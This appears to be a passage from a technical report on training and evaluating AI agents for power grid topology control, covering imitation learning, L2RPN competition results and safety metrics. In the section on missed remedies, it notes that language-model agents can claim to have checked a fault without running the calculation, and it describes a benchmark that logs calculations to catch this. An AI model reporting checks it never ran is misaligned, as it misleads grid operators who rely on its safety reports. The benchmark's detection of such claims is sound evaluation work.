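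The comparison is also slightly unfair to the N-1 expert. That expert was designed for an intact grid, so the researchers replaced it with the greedy expert during each random outage.

### Soft labels

A conventional "hard" training label gives the expert's action full credit and every other action none. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) used soft labels, which divide the credit among actions according to how well they work. Its expert is again a greedy program, which acts when any line exceeds 90% loading. The program already simulates all 2,030 available actions to find the best one, and soft labels use the results that hard labels discard.

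For each action a in situation s, the researchers take the maximum loading ρ<sub>max</sub> that would result and calculate a score e<sub>a</sub> = 1 − ρ<sub>max</sub>. The soft label is then

Ψ(a | s) = exp(e<sub>a</sub>/τ) / Σ exp(e<sub>a′</sub>/τ)

where the sum runs over all actions a′ and τ = 0.01 controls how sharply the credit falls. With this value, each extra percentage point of loading divides an action's credit by about 2.7.

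Suppose only three actions are available, and they would leave the maximum loading at 85%, 86% and 95%. Their soft labels are 73%, 27% and 0.003%. Two agents both give the best action a probability of 50%, but the first gives 49% to the second-best action and 1% to the worst, while the second does the reverse. With hard labels, both agents have a loss of 0.69. Hassouna and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far an agent's probabilities are from the soft labels. The divergence is 0.12 for the first agent and 1.16 for the second.

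Soft labels give some successful actions much less credit than others. An action that leaves the loading at 89% meets the 90% limit but receives less than one-fiftieth of the credit of one that leaves it at 85%. The score also covers only the grid with every remaining line in service, so an action can receive high credit and still breach the N-1 rule.

The tests ran the agents on a simulated grid with 118 substations, using 52 week-long scenarios repeated with 20 random seeds. Under the competition's scoring, doing nothing scores 0 and completing every scenario scores 80.

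| Agent | Mean score | Median survival, out of 2,016 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy expert | 37.91 | 1,014 |
| Graph network, hard labels | 38.28 | 1,048 |
| Graph network, soft labels | 43.84 | 1,293 |
| Graph network, soft labels and N-1 check | 44.43 | 1,299 |

The network only matched its expert when trained on hard labels, but soft labels raised its score by nearly 15%. Soft labels also improved a simpler network without the graph structure, from 37.54 to 40.73, so much of the gain comes from the labels.

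The soft-label agent simulates the actions on its ranked list in order and takes the first that brings the maximum loading below 90%. If none does, it does nothing. The order of the whole list therefore matters, but hard labels give the network very little information about the order below first place.

The version with the N-1 check simulates line failures for the ten highest-ranked actions and picks the action with the lowest worst-case loading. It scored 17% above the greedy expert, a difference that Hassouna and colleagues found statistically significant. Adding the check raised the mean score by only 0.6 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was more than 3, and the median score fell slightly. The researchers simulated only the line failures that the test could produce, and they excluded one line whose loss always causes a cascade within three steps.

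Even the best agent survived only about 1,300 steps in the median run, or four and a half days out of seven. If the task is this hard and an agent can only take topology actions, imitating the expert better does not make it ready for use.

Developers could apply the same idea to validation. Besides the agreement rate, they could report the share of situations in which the agent's action works about as well as the expert's in simulation. For operators' recorded decisions, they would also have to simulate the alternatives, since the records contain only the action taken.

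### Outages missing from the training data

Agreement can fall sharply when the grid's layout changes. An ordinary neural network receives the state of the grid as one long list of numbers and must learn from examples which pieces of equipment affect each other. A graph neural network passes information along the grid's connections, so it can use a changed layout directly. In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) compared both kinds of network on the 14-substation grid, using the same training data as before.

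They tested two graph designs. The basic design links each piece of equipment only to others on its own busbar and to the far end of its line. It provides no direct information about the substation's other busbar, even though an action would move the equipment there. The extended design adds links to equipment on the other busbar and treats each kind of link separately.

On familiar layouts, the ordinary network agreed with the experts 76.6% of the time, the basic graph network 73.0% and the extended one 78.5%. The extended network's agreement was 95.3% when no substation was split, but only 64.1% when the topology had already been changed by splitting at least one.

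For the unfamiliar layouts, the researchers disconnected two lines that had always been in service in the training data. They also trained another set of extended graph networks on examples with these outages, to show what was achievable.

| Network | Agreement, familiar layouts | Agreement, unfamiliar outages | Days completed, familiar outages | Days completed, unfamiliar outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
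| Ordinary | 76.6% | 34.7% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Basic graph | 73.0% | 61.1% | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| Extended graph | 78.5% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Extended graph, trained on these outages | | 80.7% | | 92.7% |

The ordinary network's agreement fell by 42 percentage points, while the share of days it completed fell by less than three. De Jong and colleagues offer two explanations. Several actions often work, so a wrong prediction need not stop the network from completing the day. Difficult days also produce many unusual examples, so many errors may fall on only a few days.

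The test accounts for some of the contrast. The random outages lasted eight hours a day in total, so the networks worked on the intact grid for the other sixteen. The unfamiliar outages were also easier to survive. An agent that did nothing completed 54% of days with unfamiliar outages, compared with 47% of days with familiar ones. The figures therefore understate the harm done by the unfamiliar layouts.

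Simulation again compensated for much of the weakness. With the N-1 expert as backup, the three networks completed between 94% and 96% of days with unfamiliar outages, slightly more than the N-1 expert's 93%. The network trained on these outages reached 98.5% with the same backup, so simulation did not fully replace relevant training examples. All of these tests used one small grid with a single line missing, so they do not show that a graph network would cope with a different grid or several simultaneous outages.

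### How small errors compound

An agreement test uses situations the expert encountered, but an agent in use faces situations that its own earlier actions helped to create. If it splits the wrong busbar at 9:00, the grid at 9:05 has a topology the expert would have avoided. The training data may contain nothing like that topology, so another mistake becomes more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

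J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

J(π) is the agent's expected total cost over T steps, and J(π\*) is the expert's. The cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the agent chooses differently from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an informal argument for why the bound grows with T². The probability that the agent makes its first error at step t is ε(1 − ε)<sup>t−1</sup>. In the worst case, it never recovers and incurs the maximum loss on each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The first error can occur at any of T steps and affect up to T steps, so the expected loss is at most T²ε. It also cannot exceed T, the loss from getting every step wrong.

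A day has 288 five-minute steps, so with an error rate of 1%, the bound on the extra cost is 288² × 0.01, or about 829. A day's total cost cannot exceed 288, so the bound is informative only when the error rate is below 1/288, or about 0.35%. It guarantees that the extra cost is no more than that of one fully bad step only if the agent disagrees with the expert at most once in about 83,000 steps.

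The first-error argument also shows that a 99% agreement rate is compatible with very different outcomes. An agent with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 94% chance of making at least one error during the day. If each error stays isolated, the agent makes about three in the day. If it never recovers from the first, that error affects an average of 194 steps, or 16 hours.

Longer episodes require even higher agreement for the bound to be informative. The 2026 study *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* tests its agents on episodes of up to 6,048 steps, or three weeks. At that length, agreement must exceed 99.98%.

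The bound describes the worst case. Ross and colleagues note that some problems show this quadratic growth, but power grids need not be among them. The network with 76% agreement completed most of its days, partly because it had few decisions to make. Below 97% loading it did nothing, like its experts, and on the intact grid the N-1 expert acted fewer than two times a day on average. The reset to the default topology also kept errors from carrying over to the next day.

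A more useful bound applies when the expert could repair the agent's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the agent's extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert could always undo the damage within half an hour (six steps), u would be at most 6, and a 1% error rate would add at most 6 × 288 × 0.01, or about 17. If a wrong action can start a cascade that nobody can stop, u may be close to 288, and this bound is little better than the previous one.

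In this second bound, ε is the error rate in the situations the agent itself encounters. Developers cannot measure it from the expert's records, so they have to run the agent through whole days in sequence and ask the expert what it would have done at each point.

The same procedure can supply new training data. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, in which the agent runs, the expert labels the situations it reached, and the developers retrain the agent with these examples added to the data. De Jong and colleagues recommended DAgger for grid agents but had not tried it. It suits rule-based experts, which produce a label in seconds. Human operators could label only a small sample, so developers would need to choose situations in which the agent was uncertain or the simulation check found a high loading.

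Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for some problems the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's still grows quadratically with the number of steps, even if the learner can query the expert as it goes. They also showed that a learner can do better when it has a model of how its actions change the situation. Grid agents have this advantage because a power-flow calculation predicts much of an action's immediate effect.

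## Testing agents on simulated grids

Compounding errors appear only when an agent has to deal with the results of its own earlier actions. Developers therefore use closed-loop tests, in which the agent runs a simulated grid for days or weeks. Most researchers use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that RTE provides for its Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions. De Jong and colleagues and Hassouna and colleagues also ran their imitation agents in Grid2Op.

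### How an episode runs

An episode is one continuous run, usually a week (2,016 five-minute steps) or 28 days (8,064 steps). Prepared time series set how much each load draws and how much each generator is scheduled to produce. Demand and weather therefore unfold in the same way whatever the agent does, while the topology and the line flows depend on its actions. Each step has three parts:

1. The agent receives an observation of the grid, including the topology, the loading of every line, and generation and demand.
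2. It chooses an action or does nothing. It can first try out candidates with a built-in simulation function, which uses forecasts and is therefore not always right.
3. Grid2Op applies the action, moves on to the next values of load and generation, and calculates the new flows.

The agent can move equipment between the busbars of a substation and switch lines. In most versions it can also redispatch generators, curtail renewables and use batteries. By default it may reconfigure at most one substation and switch at most one line per step, and it must then wait before changing the same equipment again.

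The simulator disconnects lines that stay overloaded for too long. Under the default settings described in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a line may stay above 100% loading for two steps before the simulator disconnects it, and the agent then cannot reconnect it for ten steps. The simulator disconnects a line above 200% immediately. If a line reaches 104% at 10:00 and the agent finds no remedy, the line is out of service by about 10:15 and stays out for most of an hour. Its flow moves to other lines and may overload them too.

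The episode ends early if a load or generator loses its connection to the grid, or if the power-flow calculation finds no solution. Many versions also include an opponent, a program that disconnects lines without warning. The simulator does not enforce the N-1 rule, so the opponent gives agents a reason to prepare for faults.

### Scores and baselines

The L2RPN score combines the cost of the agent's actions, the cost of energy lost in the lines and the cost of blackouts. The score is −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing nothing, 80 for completing the scenario safely and 100 for an ideal agent that also minimises losses. An agent's score is therefore not the percentage of scenarios it completed.

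Researchers often report the share of steps survived or the share of episodes completed instead. The share of steps survived makes an agent look better, because it includes the steps before the blackout in failed episodes. In one of the survey's own experiments, an agent survived 52% of steps but completed only 19% of episodes.

The usual baselines are an agent that does nothing and a greedy agent, which works like the greedy expert of de Jong and colleagues. RTE's package of baselines also includes an expert system that ranks topology actions by their estimated effect, and an optimiser that changes only generation and storage. The survey lists no human baseline.

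Doing nothing is easy to beat, but the greedy agent is a strong baseline. In the survey's tests on a 14-substation grid with no opponent, the greedy agent completed every 28-day episode. The best-equipped reinforcement learning agent, which combined the settings that had worked best separately, completed 94%. The greedy agent took about 0.37 seconds per decision to test 133 actions. The largest competition grid has about 73,000 actions, and testing them all would take more than three minutes per decision even if each simulation were no slower. Developers of agents for large grids therefore shorten the list of actions first.

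### The competitions from 2019 to 2023

| Competition | Substations | Main addition | Winning approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Topology actions only | Two reinforcement learning agents |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance | Reinforcement learning with a graph network |
| Summer 2020 | 36 and 118 | An opponent on the smaller grid, more renewables on the larger | Learned policy with simulation of its best candidates |
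| 2021 | 36 | Alarms to call for an operator's help | Learned policy, expert rules and emergency redispatch |
| 2022 | 118 | Less than 3% fossil generation | Learned policy trained by tree search, with redispatch |
| 2023 | 118 | Repeat of 2022, and a contest with new tests | Imitation, reinforcement learning and an optimiser |

Nearly all the successful agents combined learning with simulation and fixed rules. They did nothing while loadings were low, reconnected lines as soon as possible, and often returned to the default topology when the grid was safe. Programs with no learned policy for operating the grid also did well. One came second on the larger grid in 2020 by simulating 200 topology actions, and another came second in 2021 with 208. In 2022 such programs took second and third place. The runner-up's developers had also tried reinforcement learning, but it did not beat their brute-force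 search.

The 2022 winner came from the Austrian company enliteAI. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger et al., 2022) describes how the agent adapts AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. When a line exceeds 98% loading, the search simulates a topology action, jumps ahead to the next critical moment and tries another. This builds a tree of possible futures, and the search uses the neural network to decide which branches to explore first. It stops once it has found several ways to keep the grid safe for a while, then selects the first action on the branch that survives longest. The network is then trained on these selected actions.

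The researchers reduced 72,958 topology actions to the 2,000 that a brute-force search had chosen most often. They then tested several versions on 52 week-long scenarios, each with ten random seeds.

| Agent | Steps survived | Redispatch and curtailment per step |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 19.2% | 0 |
| Network's first choice | 50.4% | 0 |
| Greedy search of the reduced action list | 61.1% | 0 |
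| Best of the network's top 25, after simulation | 65.3% | 0 |
| Full tree search using the true future | 76.9% | 0 |
| Redispatch and curtailment only | 74.5% | 989 MW |
| Network's top 5, combined with redispatch | 82.1% | 396 MW |

Simulating the network's suggestions raised survival by 15 percentage points, so much of the performance again came from checking proposals. The full tree search could see the scenario's actual future, which no control room can. It still lost 23% of the steps, which suggests that this grid needs more than topology actions. Combining topology actions with redispatch and curtailment worked best and cut the use of those two by 60%.

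Dorfer and colleagues report steps survived, not the number of weeks that failed. The best agent of 2022 lost 17.9% of steps, so at least 17.9% of its weeks must have ended early. If failed weeks ended halfway through on average, the failure rate was about 36%. It was above 30% if they lasted at least 41% of their full length on average. The agent therefore probably failed in around a third of its weeks, although this is an estimate from the survival figure.

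Accounts disagree about who won in 2023. The survey describes a repeat of the 2022 competition, organised at Delft, in which the French company La Javaness came first and the consultancy Artelys second. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) describes a contest that RTE ran with the Île-de-France region, in which Artelys led the final ranking with 64.96 points to 64.11. These could be two separate contests, but *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) credits the agent from which La Javaness's public version derives with winning the Île-de-France contest.

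The two companies used similar methods. A greedy program generates examples, a neural network learns to imitate them, and reinforcement learning then refines the network. An optimiser adds redispatch when switching is not enough. According to Artelys' figures, the runner-up had the better operational score, 61.93 to 61.52, but Artelys won because its agent was better at warning of its own failures. La Javaness' agent still lost 28% of its simulated weeks after further improvement.

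### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) tested another AlphaZero-style agent on the 14-substation grid, the smallest competition grid. It survived 98.43% of the steps in 28-day episodes, compared with 91.80% for a strong reinforcement learning agent and 10.5% for doing nothing. The 98.43% figure is somewhat optimistic because it averages the peak performance from each of four training runs.

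The agent survived longer with a simple reward, which gave it 1 for every step on which the grid was still operating and 0 for a blackout or an illegal action. It survived 7,937 steps on average, compared with 4,484 under a more elaborate reward that also counted overloads, costs and spare capacity. The simple reward is almost identical to the measure used in the test, so the result shows that the agent is good at avoiding blackouts, but not that it would operate the grid cheaply or with comfortable margins.

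A version that searched without guidance from a learned network still survived about 7,220 steps, or 90%. Zetto and colleagues conclude that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in search and physical rules than in the learned policy. The success of programs without learning in the competitions is consistent with this.

The 2025 survey's results with an opponent seem to contradict all this. On the same small grid, no agent completed an episode when the opponent disconnected lines. The greedy agent survived 9% of the steps, and an agent that did nothing survived 2%. Yet de Jong and colleagues had found that a greedy agent completed 82% of simulated days with random outages.

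Much of the difference comes from the design of the tests. De Jong and colleagues excluded lines whose loss made the grid almost impossible to run, while the survey's opponent could attack such lines. Their episodes also lasted one day, compared with 28 days in the survey. An agent that completes 82% of days has only a 0.4% chance of completing 28 in a row, assuming the days are independent. A survival rate therefore means little without the episode length and the list of possible outages. The do-nothing baseline also varies, from 10.5% of steps in the study by Zetto and colleagues to 20.9% in the survey's test without an opponent.

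Progress on larger grids has been slower. On 118 substations, the best of Hassouna and colleagues' 2025 agents typically failed to keep the grid running for the full week. Much new research stays with the small grid because training on it takes little computation. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) compares ten ways of representing the grid for a neural network, all on a 14-substation grid. For one of them, it averages only the three of five training runs that succeeded, so the average leaves out two failures that would matter to a developer choosing a method.

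### When, where and why agents lose the grid

An average score does not explain an agent's failures. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, collected 39,635 of them on the 118-substation grid from the 2022 competition. They ran three agents through 1,662 week-long scenarios, ten times each:

- **DoNothing** never acts.
- **Senior** combines a learned policy with fixed rules and acts when a line reaches 95% loading.
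- **TopoAgent** extends Senior. From 85% loading, it also steers the grid towards complete topologies that have proved robust.

Based on the counts, DoNothing lost 99% of its weeks, Senior 70% and TopoAgent 69%. The scenarios came from the competition's training set, so unfamiliar data probably doesn't explain the losses. None of the agents could use redispatch, which probably explains part of the gap between them and the 2022 winner.

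The researchers described each failure by comparing the grid's state one step earlier with its state at the start of the week. A clustering algorithm then sorted the failures into five groups.

| State just before the failure | DoNothing | Senior | TopoAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many substations reconfigured | 10% | 61% | 58% |
| Several lines disconnected | 56% | 12% | 12% |
| Reduced demand in parts of the grid | 26% | 19% | 22% |
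| Greatly increased flow on lines | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Greatly increased generation | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The two active agents were good at preventing successive line losses, which accounted for most of DoNothing's failures. They usually failed later, with the grid far from its original topology. In these failures, an average of 5.5 substations had changed, and the median failure came after 496 steps, or 1.7 days. One step before failure, the most heavily loaded line was at only 103% on average, compared with 143% in failures with disconnected lines. An operator watching only the maximum loading would have had little warning.

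An agent that switches often will have many reconfigured substations whenever it fails, whatever the cause, so the clusters do not prove that switching caused the failures. Developers could test whether it did by rerunning the final hours of failed weeks from the default topology.

The smallest group failed fastest, after a median of half a day. The scenarios start at night, when some generators produce almost nothing, so these failures probably happened as renewable output rose on the first day. The night-time start also explains why average generation in this group appears to have grown more than a hundredfold.

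Failures were concentrated in a few places. The opponent caused 4,057 failures, about a tenth of the total, by disconnecting the line between substations 21 and 22. Without that line, the remaining connections to the nearby loads overload and a cascade follows in fewer than three steps. The agents had no permitted action that could reduce the demand. Lehna and colleagues call this a design error in the test and suggest allowing load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers. Until the organisers correct the error, those failures can't be used to judge the agents' decisions after the line is disconnected.

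Two other weak areas are more informative. One contains the few lines that link two parts of the grid, close to a generator whose output often rises to several times its starting value. In the other, the opponent can attack five lines that supply a cluster of loads. Developers could train agents specifically on these areas, and a grid company could train them on the known bottlenecks in its own network.

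The researchers also trained models to predict failure. The best one correctly classified 87% of grid states by whether they led to failure within 25 minutes, and it was equally accurate on separate validation scenarios from RTE. Its predictions were much less certain 25 minutes ahead than five minutes ahead, because an attack on a line can destabilise a grid that looked safe. Half of the test cases were failures, whereas almost every moment in a control room is safe, so even a modest error rate there would make most of the warnings false.

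### Language-model agents

Large language models offer another way to build grid agents, because they can propose actions without special training on grid data. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among five programs. The first reads the grid, and the second uses a language model to write a plan. The third carries out the plan on a simulated copy of the grid, and the fourth recalculates the flows and voltages to check whether the problems are gone. If the plan did not help, the system restores the copy and tries again. The fifth program writes an explanation.

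The researchers tested the system on three standard grids with up to 69 nodes. A script created from a few to 29 problems at once, such as overloads, voltages outside their limits and areas without supply. Four of the six language models solved every case, with average times ranging from under six to more than 16 seconds. The two smallest solved 63% and 44% of cases. All six models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

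The task was much easier than an L2RPN episode in one respect, because each case was a single snapshot and the system never had to deal with the later effects of its plan. It could also relieve overloads by placing new batteries anywhere, while a control room operator can only use batteries that already exist.

Zhang and colleagues compared the language models only with one another, although they write that their system significantly outperforms traditional approaches. They leave a comparison with conventional optimisers to future work, and they did not test operators. They recommend that in any live use the system should at first only give advice.

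GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, also connects language models to conventional solvers. It answers engineers' requests for analyses, such as finding the cheapest secure generation plan or checking the effect of a fault. Checking whether an agent answers such requests correctly doesn't show whether it can keep a grid running.

Neither system fits easily into the existing tests. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed such agents in power systems and three other engineering fields and found no standard way to evaluate whether they can be trusted. A reasonable first step would be to run language-model agents through the same L2RPN weeks as the other agents, with the same permitted actions.

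### What survival scores leave out

An agent can survive a week while repeatedly coming close to a blackout. In the survey's tests without an opponent, the greedy agent completed every episode but spent almost twice as much of its time with an overloaded line as the basic reinforcement learning agent, which completed 79% of them. Survival also doesn't measure how much an agent switches or what its actions cost. The L2RPN score includes costs, but a single total can hide a few dangerous decisions, and neither measure directly tests whether the grid would have withstood the next fault.

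The simulator also does some of the operator's work by keeping voltages within range and balancing generation with demand. A perfect score would therefore not show whether an agent could handle a voltage failure like the one that blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025. Grid2Op also simplifies the physics by calculating a settled state for each five-minute step, whereas in November 2006 the European grid split apart about 15 seconds after the first line disconnected.

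Switching is easier in the simulator than in a real substation. One simulated action can regroup all the equipment at a substation at once, while real staff must operate breakers and disconnectors in a safe order. Competition grids have two busbars per substation, and real substations may have more. Newer versions of Grid2Op allow additional busbars, but no known study had used them, according to the 2025 survey.

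The data is synthetic too. The 2023 competition supplied 832 generated weeks, nearly 16 years of operation, on an adapted textbook grid with 186 lines. RTE's archive covers more than 11,000 lines. Generated scenarios are useful for practice, but they contain only the kinds of difficulty that their designers included. Artelys' talk *Trusted-AI tools to support operators in the Energy Transition* (January 2026) named data as the main obstacle to moving from the competition to the control room. Developers need data to train and validate a model, and the model requires a reliable supply of it in operation.

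The simulation also leaves out the people an operator has to coordinate with. A redispatch order takes effect without a telephone call, no neighbouring company objects, and no maintenance crew asks for a line to stay out for another hour. An agent in the simulation therefore has no reason to weigh the effort of coordination, which was one reason German operators objected to some of Donkiewicz and colleagues' solutions.

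One part of the 2023 competition tried to measure the gap between simulation and reality. Developers trained their agents on a simple simulator, and the organisers then tested them on a more realistic one that the developers had not seen. Artelys reports that its agent's score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, or about 7%, and rose to 63.29 after retraining on a few scenarios. This is encouraging, but the second grid was also a simulation, and like the first it had only two busbars per substation and left out the operator's colleagues, so the loss on a real grid could be much larger.

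### The missing human baseline

None of these competitions or studies measured human operators' performance on the same episodes. Any claim that an L2RPN agent or Grid-Agent is "superhuman" therefore lacks a measured human baseline. The agents are certainly faster than people at proposing an action, but beating a program that does nothing does not show that they make better decisions than people.

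A fair comparison between operators and an agent would be feasible on a small scale. Operators could not work through hundreds of simulated weeks, but each could handle a few dozen difficult hours from the same scenarios, with the same forecasts and permitted actions as the agent. They would first need time to learn the artificial grid, since much of their skill depends on knowing their own. They should also have their usual simulation tools, because an agent that simulates 25 candidate actions before choosing one has an advantage over a person working from memory.

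## Measuring safety margins, harmful actions and robustness

Evaluators have to measure the grid's state at every step and the effect of every action to find out how close the grid came to a blackout. They need more than one measure, because an agent can do well on any one of them and still be dangerous.

### Loadings, breaches and lost supply

Most of the measures start from the loading of a line. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, calculate it from the current:

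ρ<sub>ℓ</sub> = |I<sub>ℓ</sub>| / I<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>max</sup>

I<sub>ℓ</sub> is the current on line ℓ and I<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>max</sup> is its thermal limit, so ρ<sub>ℓ</sub> = 1 means a loading of 100%. In the table, ρ<sub>ℓ,c</sub> is the loading of line ℓ after the loss of element c. A power-flow calculation gives this value for each fault on the grid company's list. Δt is the length of a time step.

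| Measure | Formula | What it misses if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum N-0 loading | Largest ρ<sub>ℓ</sub>(t) over all lines and steps | Overloads that only a fault would cause |
| Maximum N-1 loading | Largest ρ<sub>ℓ,c</sub>(t) over all lines, faults and steps | How long the exposure lasts, and any fault not on the list |
| Number of N-1 breaches | Unbroken periods with ρ<sub>ℓ,c</sub>(t) > 1, counted for each pair (ℓ, c) | Size: 101% counts as much as 150% |
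| Duration of N-1 breaches | Δt × number of steps in which any ρ<sub>ℓ,c</sub>(t) > 1 | Size, and how many faults would cause an overload |
| Energy not supplied | Δt × Σ (demand − supply), over all loads and steps | Near misses, since it stays at zero until customers lose power |
| Harmful-action rate | Harmful actions / all actions proposed | Failure to act: an agent that never acts has no harmful actions |
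| Missed-remedy rate | Missed remedies / situations with an effective action available | Damage from wrong actions, and the cost of the right ones |
| Switching count | Σ n<sub>t</sub>, where n<sub>t</sub> is the number of breakers that change position at step t | Whether the switching helped |
| Computing time | Time of proposal − time of observation | Whether the proposal is any good |

Suppose the two parallel lines from the earlier example carry 60 MW each for 40 minutes, until the operator moves generation to bring each down to 50 MW. The maximum N-0 loading is 60% and the maximum N-1 loading is 120%. There are two N-1 breaches, because losing either line would overload the other, but they cover the same 40 minutes. No fault occurs, so the energy not supplied is zero.

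If the temporary limit of 130 MW from the earlier example applies, evaluators should divide by that limit instead. The N-1 loading is then 92%, which is not a breach. Two teams that treat temporary limits differently could report opposite results for the same agent.

Line loadings also don't show how much generators can still change their output. Krame Kadurha and colleagues, at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, built a controller for a 2026 competition held under the name of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project that includes RTE and TenneT. The controller combines optimisation, fixed rules and simulation, and has no learned policy. They ran it on 764 simulated weeks on a 118-substation grid, and seven ended early because the generators could not meet the required output within their limits. At the end of these seven weeks, the generators could reduce their output by a median of 79 MW in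 one step, compared with 151 MW in the completed weeks. Peak loading did not distinguish the two groups in this way. Seven failures is a small sample, but the result suggests also recording the remaining generator range as a safety margin.

An agent's slowest decisions matter more than its average computing time, because it is most likely to need a long search when the grid is in trouble. In the competition, 99% of the controller's decisions took less than 0.77 seconds and the slowest took 10.2 seconds. This is easily fast enough for five-minute steps on this grid, but a real national grid is far larger.

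### Harmful actions and missed remedies

An action is harmful if it creates or worsens a breach compared with doing nothing over the same period. Comparing the grid before and after the action can give the wrong answer, because demand keeps changing. Suppose a line's loading rises from 98% to 102% after a busbar split. The split helped if the loading would otherwise have reached 108%, but it was harmful if the loading would have stayed at 98%.

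Some actions relieve one breach and create another. An agent might reduce a line's loading from 115% to 97% while raising the N-1 loading of a second line to 103%. Strictly, this is a harmful action, although an operator might well choose it if nothing better were available. Evaluators should record such trade-offs separately so that the harmful-action rate does not combine them with plain mistakes.

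Suppose evaluators test an agent on 200 congested situations, and a search finds an effective action in 180 of them. The agent proposes an action in 150 situations. Of these, 141 relieve the congestion, six make little difference and three make it worse. The harmful-action rate is 3/150, or 2%, and the missed-remedy rate is 39/180, or 22%. If the developers add a simulation check that blocks the three harmful proposals, the harmful-action rate falls to zero but the missed-remedy rate stays at 22%, because the check doesn't replace the blocked actions with effective ones.

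At a 2% harmful-action rate, an agent that acts ten times a day would make a harmful proposal about every five days, and one that acts twice a day about every 25 days, so evaluators should also report harmful proposals per day. They should include quiet hours in the test as well, because an agent can create a breach by switching equipment on a grid that had no problem.

The missed-remedy rate is harder to measure because evaluators have to establish that a remedy existed. On the 14-substation grid, they can simulate every single action. On larger grids they need a shortlist or an optimiser, and either can miss a remedy. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' library holds 907 busbar arrangements at 40 substations, whereas the largest competition grid has about 73,000 actions. If a shortlist lacks the only effective action, evaluators will wrongly conclude that the agent had nothing to find. Their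 count of missed remedies is therefore a minimum.

An agent can also fail to notice the problem. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out grid studies, requires them to find and relieve N-1 breaches. It calls an agent "false-safe" if it omits dangerous cases or reports them without validating them. An agent gets credit for evidence only if the case appears in both its submission and a log of the calculations it ran. The log is particularly important for language-model agents, because they can write that they checked a fault without running the calculation.

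In tasks with several simultaneous failures, the agent can also run only a limited number of calculations and must choose which combinations to check. A grid with 186 lines has 17,205 possible pairs of line failures, so an agent that checks only the obvious pairs may report a dangerous grid as safe.

### Average results and the worst days

Average survival time can hide early failures. The best agent of Zetto and colleagues survived an average of 7,937 of 8,064 steps (98.43%), with a standard deviation of 515 across scenarios. The strongest reinforcement learning agent without tree search averaged 7,403 steps, with a standard deviation of 1,372. In both cases, the mean plus one standard deviation exceeds the episode length, so the spread must come mostly from a minority of episodes that ended far too early.

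The mean number of steps lost, m, and the standard deviation, s, also give a minimum for the share of episodes that failed, which is m²/(m² + s²). For the best agent, m is 127, so at least about 6% of its episodes ended early. For the other agent, m is 661 and the minimum is about 19%. If exactly 6% of the best agent's episodes failed, each failed episode lost a little over seven days on average. Failures that large are hard to infer from a figure of "98.43% survival". These estimates are approximate because the published values average four training runs.

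Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the bad outcomes directly. It is the mean of the worst few per cent of results. With n results sorted from worst to best, and α as the share to include,

CVaR<sub>α</sub> = (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>k</sub>) / k, where k = αn

The following table gives invented results for two agents over ten days, measured in minutes of N-1 breach per day:

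| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 27.5 |
| Agent B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 110 | 60 | 18 | 85 |

With ten days and α = 20%, k is 2. Agent A's two worst days had 30 and 25 minutes of breach, a mean of 27.5. Agent B's had 110 and 60, a mean of 85. B has the lower average over all ten days and had no breach on most of them, but its mean for the two worst days is about three times A's. A grid company would want to know what happened on days 9 and 10 before preferring B.

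The single worst day would show the same thing here, but in a long test it depends heavily on luck. The 95th percentile marks only where the worst 5% of days begin, so it stays the same whether those days are slightly worse than that threshold or catastrophic.

CVaR needs a lot of data because it uses only the worst days of the test. Evaluators need 400 test days for the worst 5% to contain 20 days. The result also depends on the quantity they choose to measure. If they use breach minutes, CVaR gives a minute at 101% loading the same weight as a minute at 150%. CVaR cannot account for a storm or double fault that the test never simulated.

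### The simulation check and the errors that pass it

A simulation check applies the proposed action to a copy of the grid's current state, inserts the forecast demand and generation for the next step, and solves the power-flow equations. It then compares the line loadings with their limits and with the loadings expected if no action is taken. To check the N-1 rule, it repeats the calculation for each possible fault.

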